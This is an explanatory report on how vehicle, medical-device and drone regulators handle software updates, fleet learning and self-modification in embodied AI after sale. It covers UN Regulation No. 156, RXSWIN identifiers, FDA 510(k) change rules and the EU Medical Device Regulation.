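# Governing Software Updates, Learning and Self-Modification in Robots, Drones and Other Embodied AI After Sale

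## How robots, drones and vehicles change after they are sold

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or an automated vehicle. These machines keep changing after sale. Makers send them new software over the internet, and some retrain a shared model on data from machines in use. Researchers have also built robots that write new skills for themselves. Product safety law developed around products that changed little after leaving the factory, and regulators have had to extend it to cover software. Regulators of road vehicles and medical devices have gone furthest, with rules on which changes need new approval, how makers must manage updates, and what happens when an update proves dangerous. It is much less settled how far any of this applies to household robots or delivery drones.

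Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede in *Embodied AI* that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device to set recent machines apart from older robots. The newer machines do differ technically, though, because a neural network does much of what hand-written code used to do.

### Learned controllers, weights and frozen software

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors. In a conventional robot, engineers write it line by line: when the arm comes within a certain distance of its end stop, slow down. A learned controller replaces those lines with a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. In symbols,

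*a* = *f*(*o*, *θ*)

where *o* is the sensor data, *a* the command to the motors, *f* the calculation and *θ* the weights. Programmers write *f*. Training sets *θ*, by adjusting the numbers over and over until the commands produce the movement that the engineers want.

*Introducing Helix 02*, from the US humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a network of 10 million weights that keeps the company's robot balanced and moving. The network replaced 109,504 lines of C++ code. It takes in joint states and body motion and outputs motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and then transferred it to real robots. Two more layers sit above it. One turns camera images and touch into target joint positions, and a slower one interprets the scene and the spoken or written task.

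An engineer could search the old code for the line that limited a knee joint, but nobody can search ten million weights that way, because each movement depends on a great many of them at once. A maker can retrain the network and send out a file with new values for *θ* without changing any line of *f*. The robot may then walk or grip differently, although a comparison of the program code before and after would show no difference. Because the weights are the part that matters most, a rule that covers "software" has to include them.

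Software is frozen when nothing in it, including its learned weights, changes between approved releases. Freezing gives testers a fixed system to examine, so the same sensor readings produce the same commands, apart from any randomness the designers added. The machine may still behave differently in use because its sensor readings change.

### Five routes of change

The most familiar way these products change after sale is through an update from the maker. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) describes a typical example from November 2026, when the maker of a small humanoid sent out a numbered over-the-air update that changed its voice interaction, dancing, daily operation and coordination with other robots. Updates can also remove protections. On 13 January 2025 the drone maker DJI (2025) replaced its own maps of restricted airspace in the United States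 with data from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and turned its no-fly zones there into warning zones on most of its drones. It began doing the same worldwide on 17 November 2025, and DroneDJ (2025) reported that the drones would no longer be prevented from taking off in sensitive areas such as airports.

DJI defended the decision by saying that the operator is responsible for where a drone flies. It also argued that regulators had not made geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of mapped areas) compulsory in more than ten years, and that a similar change in the European Union had brought no evidence of greater risk. The company added that the system had only ever been educational, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off. Whatever the merits of these arguments, the maker took the decision, and its date is public. For about ten months,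 a drone in the United States could warn its pilot while the same model, in a country the change had not yet reached, still would not start.

Fleet learning improves a shared model with data or model changes from many machines in use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, tested it on 16 two-armed robots performing eight tasks, including restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. The robots sent records of their successes and failures, along with occasional human corrections, to a central learner. The learner adjusted one shared policy (the network that turns images and an instruction into movements) and periodically sent the new version back to the robots. Average success reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real operation. The developers ran the trial themselves, and the figure measures task completion, not safety.

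Who decides what changes is less clear here than with an ordinary release. People choose the goal and start the process, but in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a trial with 96 robots, an algorithm selects which recorded attempts to keep and how they shape the next policy. A log could record the time of each redeployment, but there may be several in a day, and they need not come with version numbers or release notes. Robots on the same task in that trial share a policy, but individual robots may run different versions of it while learning proceeds.

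In self-modification, a machine changes its own weights, skills, memory or rules without the maker deciding to release the change. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, a research system of the same name, tested mostly in simulation, in which a language model writes the robot's control programs. When a simulated robot kept failing to reach a radio on a table, the model traced the fault to a navigation target too close to the table's edge and wrote a routine for approaching from other sides. After an automated check, the system stored the repair for later tasks. The language model's weights stayed the same while the library of notes and code around it grew. No person has to approve such a change, though a log can show when it happened, if somebody keeps one. Two robots with separate libraries would begin to diverge with the first repair.

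Some robots depend on a model that runs in a data center, where the supplier can replace it. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, patrols industrial sites and takes pictures that an inspection tool uses to read gauges, count pallets and detect puddles. On 8 April 2026, the company moved every customer of that tool to a version built on Google's Gemini models. It keeps refining the models in the cloud, so results change without a software update on the customer's side, and customers must share data for training. Boston Dynamics says customers also get new capabilities on the same software and hardware. These changes affect what the system reports about a site, not how Spot moves, but both matter to a plant that relies on the robot to find spills.

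Suppliers of AI models replace them on their own schedules. On 14 April 2026, Google (2026) released a new robotics model to developers and gave 16 days' notice that it would shut down the previous one. The new model remained available until 31 August, with 32 days' notice of its shutdown. Since 8 October, Google has automatically redirected requests for two older general-purpose models to newer ones, so a developer's program can request one model and receive answers from another. These dates apply to Google's public interface, and a partner such as Boston Dynamics may have different terms. Still, they show that the supplier, or the robot's maker as its customer, decides when to switch models, and the owner hardly ever does. The supplier can identify the exact day of the switch, but the robot's own version number may not change. Machines that call the same model at least stay alike, since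 they all switch together.

A machine's behavior can also change without anyone altering it. Wang and colleagues point out that, unlike in a fixed test, robots in real use keep meeting new objects, layouts and users. If one of their grocery robots had frozen weights and the shop's suppliers redesigned their packaging, its success rate could fall. Changes in hardware also affect behavior, because the same command moves a worn joint differently and a sensor that has slipped out of calibration gives the controller false readings. Accumulated memory is a third cause. A home robot that keeps a map of the rooms and a record of past requests will act on a fuller record next year, even if its skills and rules stay the same. When such a record starts to work as a new rule, the change starts to become self-modification. Nobody decides to make these changes, they have no specific date to record, and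 they differ from machine to machine.

Behavior drift is a change in what a machine does, or how well it does it, without a declared update. To the owner, the unannounced replacement of a cloud model looks the same as drift.

### Three ways to control a product

Governments have three basic ways to control a product of this kind, and they often combine them.

When a product needs approval before sale, the maker may not sell it until an authority has examined it, or had a laboratory examine it, and approved it. Cars in the European Union, Japan and many other countries need type approval, in which the authority approves a design once for all vehicles of that design. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the carmaker declares that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The regulator tests vehicles already on the market, investigates defects and can require a recall,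 which obliges the maker to remedy the fault. If the fault is in the software, the remedy may be another update.

The remaining way is to audit the maker's processes. Inspectors look at how a company plans, tests and records its changes, rather than at each change. UN Regulation No. 156 adds such an audit to type approval for vehicles whose software the maker updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines several methods for medical devices. It reviews most devices of moderate or high risk before sale and inspects their makers' quality systems, but lets most low-risk devices onto the market without prior review. It can also agree in advance to specified later changes through a predetermined change control plan.

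Approval, self-certification and audit each have a weakness once the product starts to change. An approval covers only the version the examiners saw, so somebody must decide how much the product can change before it needs a new examination, and a useful fix may have to wait for that examination. Self-certification is quick, but correction begins only after a fault comes to light, perhaps through an accident. An audit can keep pace with frequent updates because the work of auditing does not grow with each one, but for the same reason it offers little assurance about any particular update. All three also work best when an identifiable company makes a change at an identifiable moment, as with a numbered release, so they are poorly suited to gradual changes such as a robot's camera slowly going out of alignment.

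### Why the stakes are higher for physical machines

A faulty update can cause a robot to strike someone directly, whereas a chatbot's output usually does harm only after a person acts on it. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. This does not prove that the AI caused the rise, since the pace of work may also have changed. Their other concern is more relevant to updates. Controllers trained in simulation often behave differently in the real world, so a robot running new weights that passed every simulated test can still behave unexpectedly on the factory floor.

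Older industrial robots avoided much of this because their movements were fixed in advance. Engineers could map the path of an arm and put a cage around it, as Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue*, whereas a robot that runs on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model trained on very broad data) works out its plan on the spot. The same movement can be harmless or disastrous depending on the situation, such as tilting a kettle over a mug or over a child's hand. Barez wants safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These layers would also limit the harm from a bad update, provided that updates do not change them. An update removed DJI's take-off block, which was a crude layer of this kind.

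Shared software can repeat the same fault across a whole fleet. Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that a fault appears once in 100,000 hours of operation and each robot works 2,000 hours a year. One robot would show the fault about once in 50 years, so an ordinary trial would be unlikely to find it. A fleet of 10,000 robots with identical weights would work 20 million hours a year and show the fault about 200 times. If all of them received the fault in the same overnight update, the first case would appear within about two days on average. This is a reason to send an update to a few machines first and have somebody monitor them.

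A maker can often restore a robot's previous weights, which prevents the next injury but does not help anyone the robot has already hurt. Sometimes the earlier software is no longer available. When Google shut down its older robotics model on 30 April 2026, developers who had relied on it through the public interface had to move to its successor or do without. A robot that has rewritten its skills hundreds of times can return to an earlier state only if a copy of that state exists.

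These difficulties suggest three questions for testing any rule on changes after sale, however those changes happen. Under the rule, does someone other than the machine know that a change has happened? Does someone with the power to refuse the change assess it before the machine acts on it among people? Can someone reverse the change and restore the earlier behavior?

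## When a software change to a vehicle or medical device needs new approval

In both vehicle and medical device law, the maker is the first to judge whether a software change needs new approval. The authority learns of a change beforehand only if the maker concludes that it must seek approval. The wording of the legal test therefore matters a great deal, as does the record the maker keeps when it decides not to seek approval.

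### Vehicles: does the old approval still fit?

Under the European Union's (2024) definition, type approval can cover a whole vehicle or a single system or component. A car needs many such approvals because separate UN regulations cover its brakes, steering, emergency braking and lane keeping. One software update can affect several of these approvals.

*UN Regulation No. 156* obliges a vehicle maker to have a process for finding out which. The maker assesses whether the update affects any type-approved system, and in particular whether it alters a parameter that the authority used to define or approve that system. It also assesses whether the update adds, changes or switches on functions that the vehicle lacked, or had switched off, at the time of approval. That second assessment must consider:

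- whether entries in the information package, the file of descriptions behind the approval, have to change;
- whether the old test results no longer cover the modified vehicle;
- whether any modified function affects the vehicle's type approval.

Suppose an update raised a lane-keeping system's maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The maker would have to go back to the authority, because the file would give the wrong maximum speed and the test drives would have covered only much lower speeds. A new layout for the music player would normally affect neither the file nor the tests.

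The *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), which the Indian vehicle testing agency ICAT adapted from UN guidance, allows a maker to send out an update without contacting the authority if the update does not affect the compliance of any approved system, as with an ordinary bug fix. The maker must still document the changes and deliver them safely and securely. If the update "may or will" affect compliance, the maker must first seek an extension or a new certification.

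An extension of approval adds the modified version to an existing approval, so the maker doesn't need a new one. Regulation No. 156 sets out a typical procedure for approvals granted under it. The maker notifies the authority of the modification, and the authority either accepts that the vehicle still meets the requirements or demands a further test report from its technical service, the organization that carries out the tests. The authority then confirms, extends or refuses the approval and informs the other countries that apply the Regulation. The form it uses, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) reproduces, has spaces for the approval number, the extension number and the reason for the extension.

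Extensions are awkward to apply to cars that people already own. If braking rules tighten in 2028, new cars will have to meet them but cars sold in 2025 will not, even though the maker may want to send both the same fix. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a first series of amendments to Regulation No. 156 in November 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*), but this difficulty remains. In a working paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), France proposed in April 2026 to let makers apply for new approvals that distinguish the software of registered vehicles from that of new ones. The proposal would also let a maker seek extensions for cars on the road after it had stopped building the model. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a version that would add such provisions to 13 UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and automated lane keeping.

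For every update, the maker must record the purpose, the systems that the update may affect, which of those have type approval, whether the update affects their compliance, and whether it sought approval. The authority that certified the maker's update processes may check at any time that those processes still meet the Regulation. ICAT expects the authority to audit a sample of the records periodically, and mentions market surveillance as a check on updates that the maker chose not to report. Any outside review of a record will therefore usually come after the update has reached the cars.

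The test also has a gap, because it is tied to compliance and not to safety as such. Regulation No. 156 requires the maker to assess and record effects on any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation. But in the sequence that ICAT describes, the maker goes to the authority only if the change affects a type-approved system. If a change made a car more dangerous in a situation that no regulation tests, the maker should record it but might not have to report it to the authority.

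The same distinction determined which makers had to comply first. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the Regulation applied in the EU to new vehicle types from July 2022 if the maker's updates affected type-approved characteristics after registration. It applied to other new types from July 2024. A maker that judged that its updates did not affect those characteristics therefore had two more years before anyone audited how it made such judgments.

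### US medical devices: could the change matter to safety?

Like type approval, FDA's review covers a device as it stands at one moment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). For most moderate-risk devices, the maker submits a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices that FDA has authorized took this route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is based on clinical evidence.

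A device with 510(k) clearance needs a new notification under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or amounts to a major change in intended use. The maker may not sell the changed device until FDA clears it. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), concedes that the agency and device makers have sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently. Elsewhere, FDA defends the loose wording as essential flexibility. The companion guidance for other kinds of changes, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, uses the same threshold.

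Because this test includes the word "could", a maker cannot wait for evidence of harm. The test also covers improvements, so a maker that changes a device's software to improve clinical results significantly, or to remove a known risk, will probably need a new 510(k) for that reason alone.

For other changes FDA offers a flowchart, which the maker works through in order:

1. If the change only strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else, the maker documents it and stops there.
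2. The same generally goes for a change that only returns the device to the specification FDA last cleared.
3. Otherwise the maker looks at serious harm, meaning an injury that needs professional medical treatment, permanent impairment or death. A new 510(k) is likely necessary if the change creates or alters a risk of such harm that the cleared device does not already control effectively. It is also likely necessary if preventing such harm takes a new or modified safeguard.
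4. If neither applies, the maker considers whether the change could significantly affect clinical functions or performance closely tied to the intended use. If it could, a new 510(k) is again likely necessary.

If a device maker's risk assessment shows that a software change could significantly affect safety, it must submit the change to FDA even when every routine test goes well. If it decides not to submit and a test then gives an unexpected result, it has to reconsider. FDA also warns that software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics cannot give their probability. When a maker cannot estimate how likely harm is, FDA wants it to judge the risk by severity alone.

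The guidance gives two hypothetical surgical robots as examples. Each has primary and secondary sensors that track its moving parts, and it halts if the two sets of readings disagree by more than a set amount. To reduce false stops, the first maker widens the tolerance, which lets the tip of the instrument travel farther after a component fails. This robot needs a new 510(k), even though the maker has analyzed the extra movement and found it safe, because it no longer meets the specification that FDA relied on. The second maker reduces false stops by improving the calculation of movement, and keeps the old limit at the tip. That change passes the flowchart's question about safeguards and goes on to the last step.

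If a device maker decides that a software change doesn't need new approval, it writes down its reasoning and keeps the record. FDA investigators can demand the record, but the maker sends the agency nothing at the time and can release the changed software the same day.

The supplement rule for high-risk devices, 21 CFR 814.39, is stricter. The maker must get FDA's approval of a supplement before it makes a change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant. The maker still judges first whether a change has such an effect. But it must include even changes that have no effect in its periodic reports, so FDA learns of them without an inspection.

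### EU medical devices: a threshold that varies with risk

In the EU, notified bodies assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class. These are independent organizations designated by national authorities. How closely a notified body follows later changes to a device depends on what it examined in its initial assessment.

For devices in the highest class, and for many implants in the class below, the notified body examines each device's design and issues a certificate for it. Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, then requires the maker to get the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. As in the US rule for high-risk devices, the effect does not have to be significant. The maker must tell the notified body when it plans such a change, and the notified body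 decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

Most surgical and rehabilitation robots fall into the middle risk classes, where the notified body certifies the maker's quality system and examines the technical files of a sample of devices. Annex IX requires the maker to report plans for substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. New weights for one robot do not clearly count as either. The Medical Device Regulation also requires notified bodies to agree by contract which changes makers will report, and to have ways of checking how significant those changes are. A private contract may therefore set the practical threshold for an ordinary surgical robot. Whether or not a change is reported, the maker keeps the technical file up to date, and the notified body audits the maker at least once a year.

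### One retrained detector under each set of rules

Suppose a company makes a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images. The network triggers the emergency brakes in a car and stops a surgical robot's arm when a nurse leans into its path. The company retrains the network on newly collected images and prepares a file of new weights, without changing any code. In the company's own trials, the share of people detected rises from 98.0% to 98.8%, but it falls slightly in one uncommon case, when people are partly hidden behind something large.

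No set of rules lets the company argue that nothing has changed because the code is the same. Regulation No. 156 defines software as digital data and instruction, and weights are data. FDA's 2017 guidance defines it more narrowly, as a "set of electronic instructions", which fits weights less clearly. But the underlying regulation covers any significant change in a device's design, whatever form it takes. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on AI-enabled devices, applies that regulation to changes in AI functions unless a predetermined change control plan already covers them.

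The car's information package may well need no changes, since it can describe what the braking system does without describing its model weights. The old test results are harder to rely on, because the authority tested the braking with the old weights and nobody can work out from that test how the car will brake with new ones. On a strict reading, the results no longer cover the vehicle, and the maker needs at least to consult the authority. On a looser reading, the maker can repeat the tests itself and, if the car still stops in time, conclude that the update does not affect compliance.

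The strict reading seems to me the better fit for a network that decides when to brake, 

because retraining can alter its response to any image. ICAT's sequence leaves room for the looser one, since everything in it turns on compliance. Neither reading does much for the people half hidden behind large objects. If no approval test includes such a person, the network can get worse at seeing them and the car will still comply.

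The surgical robot's manufacturer has a harder case to make in the United States. The retraining has nothing to do with cybersecurity, and it counts as a return to specification only if the old weights fell short of what FDA cleared and the new ones do no more than correct that. At the third step, the company has to admit that the detector is a safeguard and that a heavy arm could seriously injure someone the detector misses. Its only good remaining argument is that a separate mechanism, such as a force limit that does not depend on the network, already stops the arm before it can hurt anyone. If that is true, the cleared device controls the risk and the company can go on to the last step.

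FDA's closest example at that step is an improved algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. It needs a new 510(k) because the improvement changes how many real events the device catches and how many false alarms it raises. The comparison is imperfect, since detecting those rhythms is the monitor's whole purpose, while avoiding nurses is incidental to a surgical robot's. More relevantly, FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same, because it may affect performance indirectly. Retraining resembles such a rewrite, since it can adjust every weight in the network. If the company retrained the detector to prevent collisions, its intention to improve safety significantly would probably be enough to require a new 510(k). A new 510(k) is therefore likely, and for a high-risk robot a supplement is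 almost certain.

In the EU, a robot in the highest class would need the notified body's approval, because a detector that halts the arm could clearly affect safety. For a robot in a middle class, whether approval is needed may depend on the contract, and the notified body might not see the new weights until its yearly audit.

The US rule is the most likely of these to have an outsider review the new weights before they run near people. But while FDA reviews the submission, hospitals keep using the detector that misses more people, and a company that expects a long review has a reason to keep the old weights. A predetermined change control plan can reduce that delay, but only for changes the company foresaw.

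### Small changes that add up

Any threshold invites a series of changes that each stay just below it. Let *v*₀ be the approved version, *v*ₖ the version after *k* updates, *d* the difference between two versions on some measure of safety, and *T* the smallest difference that counts as significant. A maker that compares each version only with the one before it checks that

*d*(*v*ₖ₋₁, *v*ₖ) < *T*

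and after *n* updates the product may be almost *n* × *T* away from what the authority approved. Suppose the surgical robot originally noticed a person at 50 cm, each update costs 1 cm, and the company treats anything under 5 cm as insignificant. After ten updates the robot notices people at 40 cm, and every update has passed.

FDA's answer is to fix the point of comparison. Each time it changes a device, the maker must compare the result with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), so the check becomes

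*d*(*v*₀, *v*ₖ) < *T*

and the robot fails it at the fifth update. Changes that a maker introduces together need assessment both singly and in combination. When a new 510(k) finally becomes necessary, it should also describe the earlier changes that did not need one, if they are of a kind that the first submission would have covered. FDA then sees much of what happened in between.

Each clearance sets a new baseline for judging later changes, so a device can still change a great deal over several submissions, though FDA reviews it each time. Another possible loophole is that a maker seeking clearance compares its device with an older one already on sale, which may itself have changed. FDA staff partly close this loophole in the webinar by saying that if the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan.

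Comparing each update with a fixed reference point reveals only the changes that the maker measures. Ten rounds of retraining could leave the overall detection rate at 98% while the network gradually got worse at detecting people in wheelchairs and better at detecting everyone else. The maker would notice only if it reported results for each group. It also has to keep the cleared version working and run both versions on the same images, because scores from different test sets are hard to compare.

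The EU's rule for the highest-risk medical devices refers to changes to the approved device. This suggests that each change should be compared with the version on the certificate, but Annex IX does not specify how to add up successive changes.

Regulation No. 156 has no explicit rule for adding up successive updates either, although its wording has much the same effect. The maker has to compare a vehicle's functions with those it had at type approval and at registration, which are both fixed points. The pass marks in the approval tests also stay the same, so a car that keeps getting worse will eventually fail, provided that the maker repeats the tests. However, the regulation does not protect performance above the pass mark. A car that stopped two meters short of a dummy pedestrian at its approval test could, after a dozen updates that each left it compliant, stop only ten centimeters short,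 and its maker might never have had to contact the authority.

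## Auditing the update process and identifying the approved software

A carmaker judges for itself whether an update needs new approval, so the authority has to rely on the maker's process for deciding. UN Regulation No. 156 therefore requires an authority to audit the maker's software update management system, which comprises its processes for planning, checking, recording and delivering updates. The regulation also provides an identifier, the RXSWIN, that links the software in a car to an approval. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) says the aim is to ensure that a vehicle's software complies, and keeps complying, with the vehicle's type approval, at a time when makers want to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already registered.

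### One update from start to finish

Suppose a carmaker has retrained the network that finds lane markings for its lane-centering function, which steers the car along the middle of its lane. The company wants to send the new weights over the air to 200,000 cars.

A maker needs a certificate of compliance for its update management system before it can get a vehicle type approved under Regulation No. 156. To get the certificate, it submits documents describing the system, signs a declaration that it has the necessary processes and will maintain them, and demonstrates them to the approval authority. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency calls this very different from the approach of conventional regulations, because its staff assess a management system and interview the people involved. The authority also tests a vehicle of each type to verify that the maker has put the documented measures into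 practice. The certificate lasts for up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it. If it expires, existing approvals remain valid, but the maker cannot get a new type approved until it has a new certificate.

The maker must now identify which cars should get the new weights, check that the update suits their last known hardware and software, and trace which other systems depend on the one it is changing. A typical difficulty is a car whose garage has fitted a newer front camera, since the maker's records may still show the old one. If the newer camera renders white paint slightly darker, a learned network's weights may match the car's configuration and still miss more lane markings. The compatibility check covers only configuration, so only the maker's own validation can show whether the network works equally well with both cameras.

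Suppose the maker decides the retraining affects the steering approval and obtains an extension. It keeps a record of the configuration of the approved systems before and after the update, the list of target vehicles, the conditions for installation, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. Authorities can ask for the list of vehicles and the software register for purposes such as market surveillance, recalls and periodic roadworthiness inspections.

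Under the security requirements, the maker must show that it protects the update from manipulation before installation starts, and that it protects the delivery system, including during that system's development. The protections must also reasonably prevent a car from accepting an invalid update. These measures establish that the file came from the maker and arrived intact, but they would not catch badly trained weights.

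A car may start installing an over-the-air update only if it has enough power to finish and to recover if something goes wrong. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. An update that ends with a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, can proceed only when someone with that skill is present or in control of the process.

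The maker must be able to tell the vehicle user beforehand what the update is for, which functions it changes, how long it will take and what will not work in the meantime. Afterward, it must be able to report whether the installation succeeded and what has changed. The Regulation does not require the user's consent. Its definition of "vehicle user" includes employees of a fleet manager and even of the manufacturer, so if a maker operates its own robotaxi, notifying its staff would appear to be enough.

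If the installation fails or stops halfway, the car must be able either to restore the previous version or to enter a safe state, meaning a mode of operation without unreasonable risk. This duty covers only the installation. If the new weights install correctly, but drivers find a month later that the car follows dark seams in the asphalt as if they were lane markings, the update has not failed in the Regulation's sense, and these provisions do not require the maker to be able to restore the old weights.

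### What an RXSWIN identifies

The X in RXSWIN stands for the number of a UN regulation. Steering equipment falls under Regulation No. 79, so the identifier for steering software is RX79SWIN. It covers all approval-relevant software that contributes to a car's steering characteristics, and this software may be spread over several control units. In the lane-centering example, these would be the power steering unit and the camera unit that runs the network. The consultancy msg's *Software identification using RxSWIN for homologation* links RXSWIN to authorities' growing attention to control-unit software, which it attributes only partly to the diesel scandal.

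An inspector can read the RXSWIN through a standard interface, at least the diagnostic port that garages use. The maker keeps an auditable register that lists, for each RXSWIN, the software versions it stands for and what the Regulation calls integrity validation data, such as checksums or hash values. If the maker does not store RXSWINs on the vehicle, it must declare the software versions and their approvals to the authority, and update that declaration whenever a version changes.

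The identifier changes less often than the software because Regulation No. 156 requires a new identifier only if a modification leads to an extension or a new approval. The following hypothetical history of one car model illustrates this.

| Event | Steering unit software | Lane network weights | RX79SWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original approval | 4.1 | A | 79-001 |
| Bug fix with no effect on approval | 4.2 | A | 79-001 |
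| Retrained network, approval extended | 4.2 | B | 79-002 |
| Network retrained again, maker sees no effect on approval | 4.2 | C | 79-002 |

An inspector who reads 79-002 can tell that the car belongs under the extended approval, but not whether it is running weights B or C. To find that out, the inspector needs the software version and the register, which must describe the software before and after each update.

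Hash values make a much stricter comparison possible. A hash function *H* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and with a well-designed function even a tiny change in the file produces a completely different string. With *θ* again standing for the weights, the check is

*H*(*θ* in the car) = *H*(*θ* in the register)

If the hash computed from the file actually in use matches the registered hash, the car almost certainly has exactly the weights that the maker registered. If the car had changed even one weight by itself, the hashes would differ. Reading a stored version number would not reveal the change. The check also does not cover a model that runs in a data center if the register lists only files in the car.

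The hash also carries no information about how the car steers. The hashes of weights B and C will differ whether the two produce nearly identical driving or very different driving. An RXSWIN with a complete register can identify which network is in the car and which approval the maker says covers it, but testing is needed to show whether that network recognizes a worn lane marking in the rain.

A further condition is that the maker lists the weights in the register. Regulation No. 156 counts digital data as software, which should cover weights, but the register needs to include only the software relevant to the RXSWIN. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted clearer wording in November 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025), the maker must let the technical service identify "all hardware and software that have an influence on performance" in an approval test, and this information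 goes into the test report. Weights that steer a car plainly influence its performance. However, the new wording is in a template resolution and binds makers only once it appears in the individual regulations.

### Cars already on the road

When a car sold years ago is updated, its original papers describe software that is no longer in it, and an inspector needs to know which software should have replaced it. A UN action plan of November 2025, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes UN vehicle rulemaking documents, therefore calls for ways to show that vehicles comply at particular points in time, not only when they reach the market. It also proposes a numbering system for approval extensions that takes account of software updates.

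In the original Regulation, the requirements for RXSWINs apply only where a vehicle type uses them. The first major amendments, the 01 series, make RXSWINs compulsory. A draft from April 2024, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have let countries stop registering new vehicles without RXSWINs by 2028. The final version passed in November 2025 with 42 votes in favor and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs. No country objected in the following six months, and the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) states that the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 for all parties that apply the Regulation.

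It soon became unclear how many identifiers a car needs under the 01 series. In a 2026 paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN task force on cybersecurity and software updates interprets the series as requiring one for every type approval that the maker assesses when it updates registered vehicles, except for systems the maker does not plan to update. Under this interpretation, the lane-centering update would need an RX79SWIN. If the same camera also triggered the emergency brakes, the braking approval would need an identifier as well.

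The paper also proposes deleting the duty to redeclare software versions to the authority whenever they change, on the grounds that the amended approval documents for each regulation will already list them. This would save paperwork, but it would also remove one of the few provisions under which an authority learns of an update that the maker considers irrelevant to approval.

Certificates must now name the series of amendments under which the authority issued them, because the 01 series of amendments to the management system rules may require makers to change their processes, as GlobalAutoRegs explains. A revised interpretation document went to the vehicle forum's June 2026 session to help authorities assess those processes consistently. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as non-mandatory guidance on how makers can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits, with reference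 to ISO 24089, the international standard for vehicle software updates.

An identifier is required, but the steering and braking regulations have no place to record it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would add an entry for it to the approval forms under each regulation. The forms would also state whether the vehicle itself holds the identifier, and manufacturers would have to supply information about the hardware and software that influence performance. The proposal, which is for the September 2026 session of GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, also includes the separate approvals for registered and new vehicles that France had suggested in April.

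GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes a revision, made soon afterwards, that leaves out the cybersecurity regulation and extends the identifiers to older series of several other regulations. The extension matters because many cars on the road were approved under those older series. GRVA asked for the amended version to be resubmitted as an official document at its next session, in January 2027.

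At a UN meeting on noise and tires in February 2026, the car industry's international association, OICA, questioned the value of adding provisions on the RXSWIN software identifier to each regulation and warned of circular references with Regulation No. 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The provisions do duplicate some of Regulation No. 156, but a steering examiner works from the steering regulation and its forms. If the identifier appears only in the maker's update records, the examiner cannot easily connect a test result to the exact software that produced it.

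### The safety case in Regulation No. 185

For automated driving, the UN has extended the audit from updates to overall safety management. In June 2026 the vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, along with a parallel global regulation for countries that do not use type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will not take effect if more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier estimate, expecting the new rules to enter into force in about a month.

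According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. A steering test can specify a curve and a speed, but no list of tests could cover everything a driverless car will meet in a city. The maker therefore has to argue that its system is safe, and the authority examines the argument.

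The safety management system, the organization behind that argument, covers the driving system's full life cycle, including the years after sale, and the authority audits it. Under draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks that the maker's safety policy sets objectives, recognizes the risks of automated driving, assigns responsibility and gives evidence of commitment. Auditors also review training plans, channels of communication, and the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety. These checks are sensible, but they don't include inspecting a car.

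The safety case concerns the car itself, and must show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The guidance lets makers choose how to make that comparison, without favoring any approach. One maker might compare the system's crash rate with that of human drivers, while another might define how a careful driver would respond in a given situation and test the system against that. Authorities will therefore face arguments that are hard to compare.

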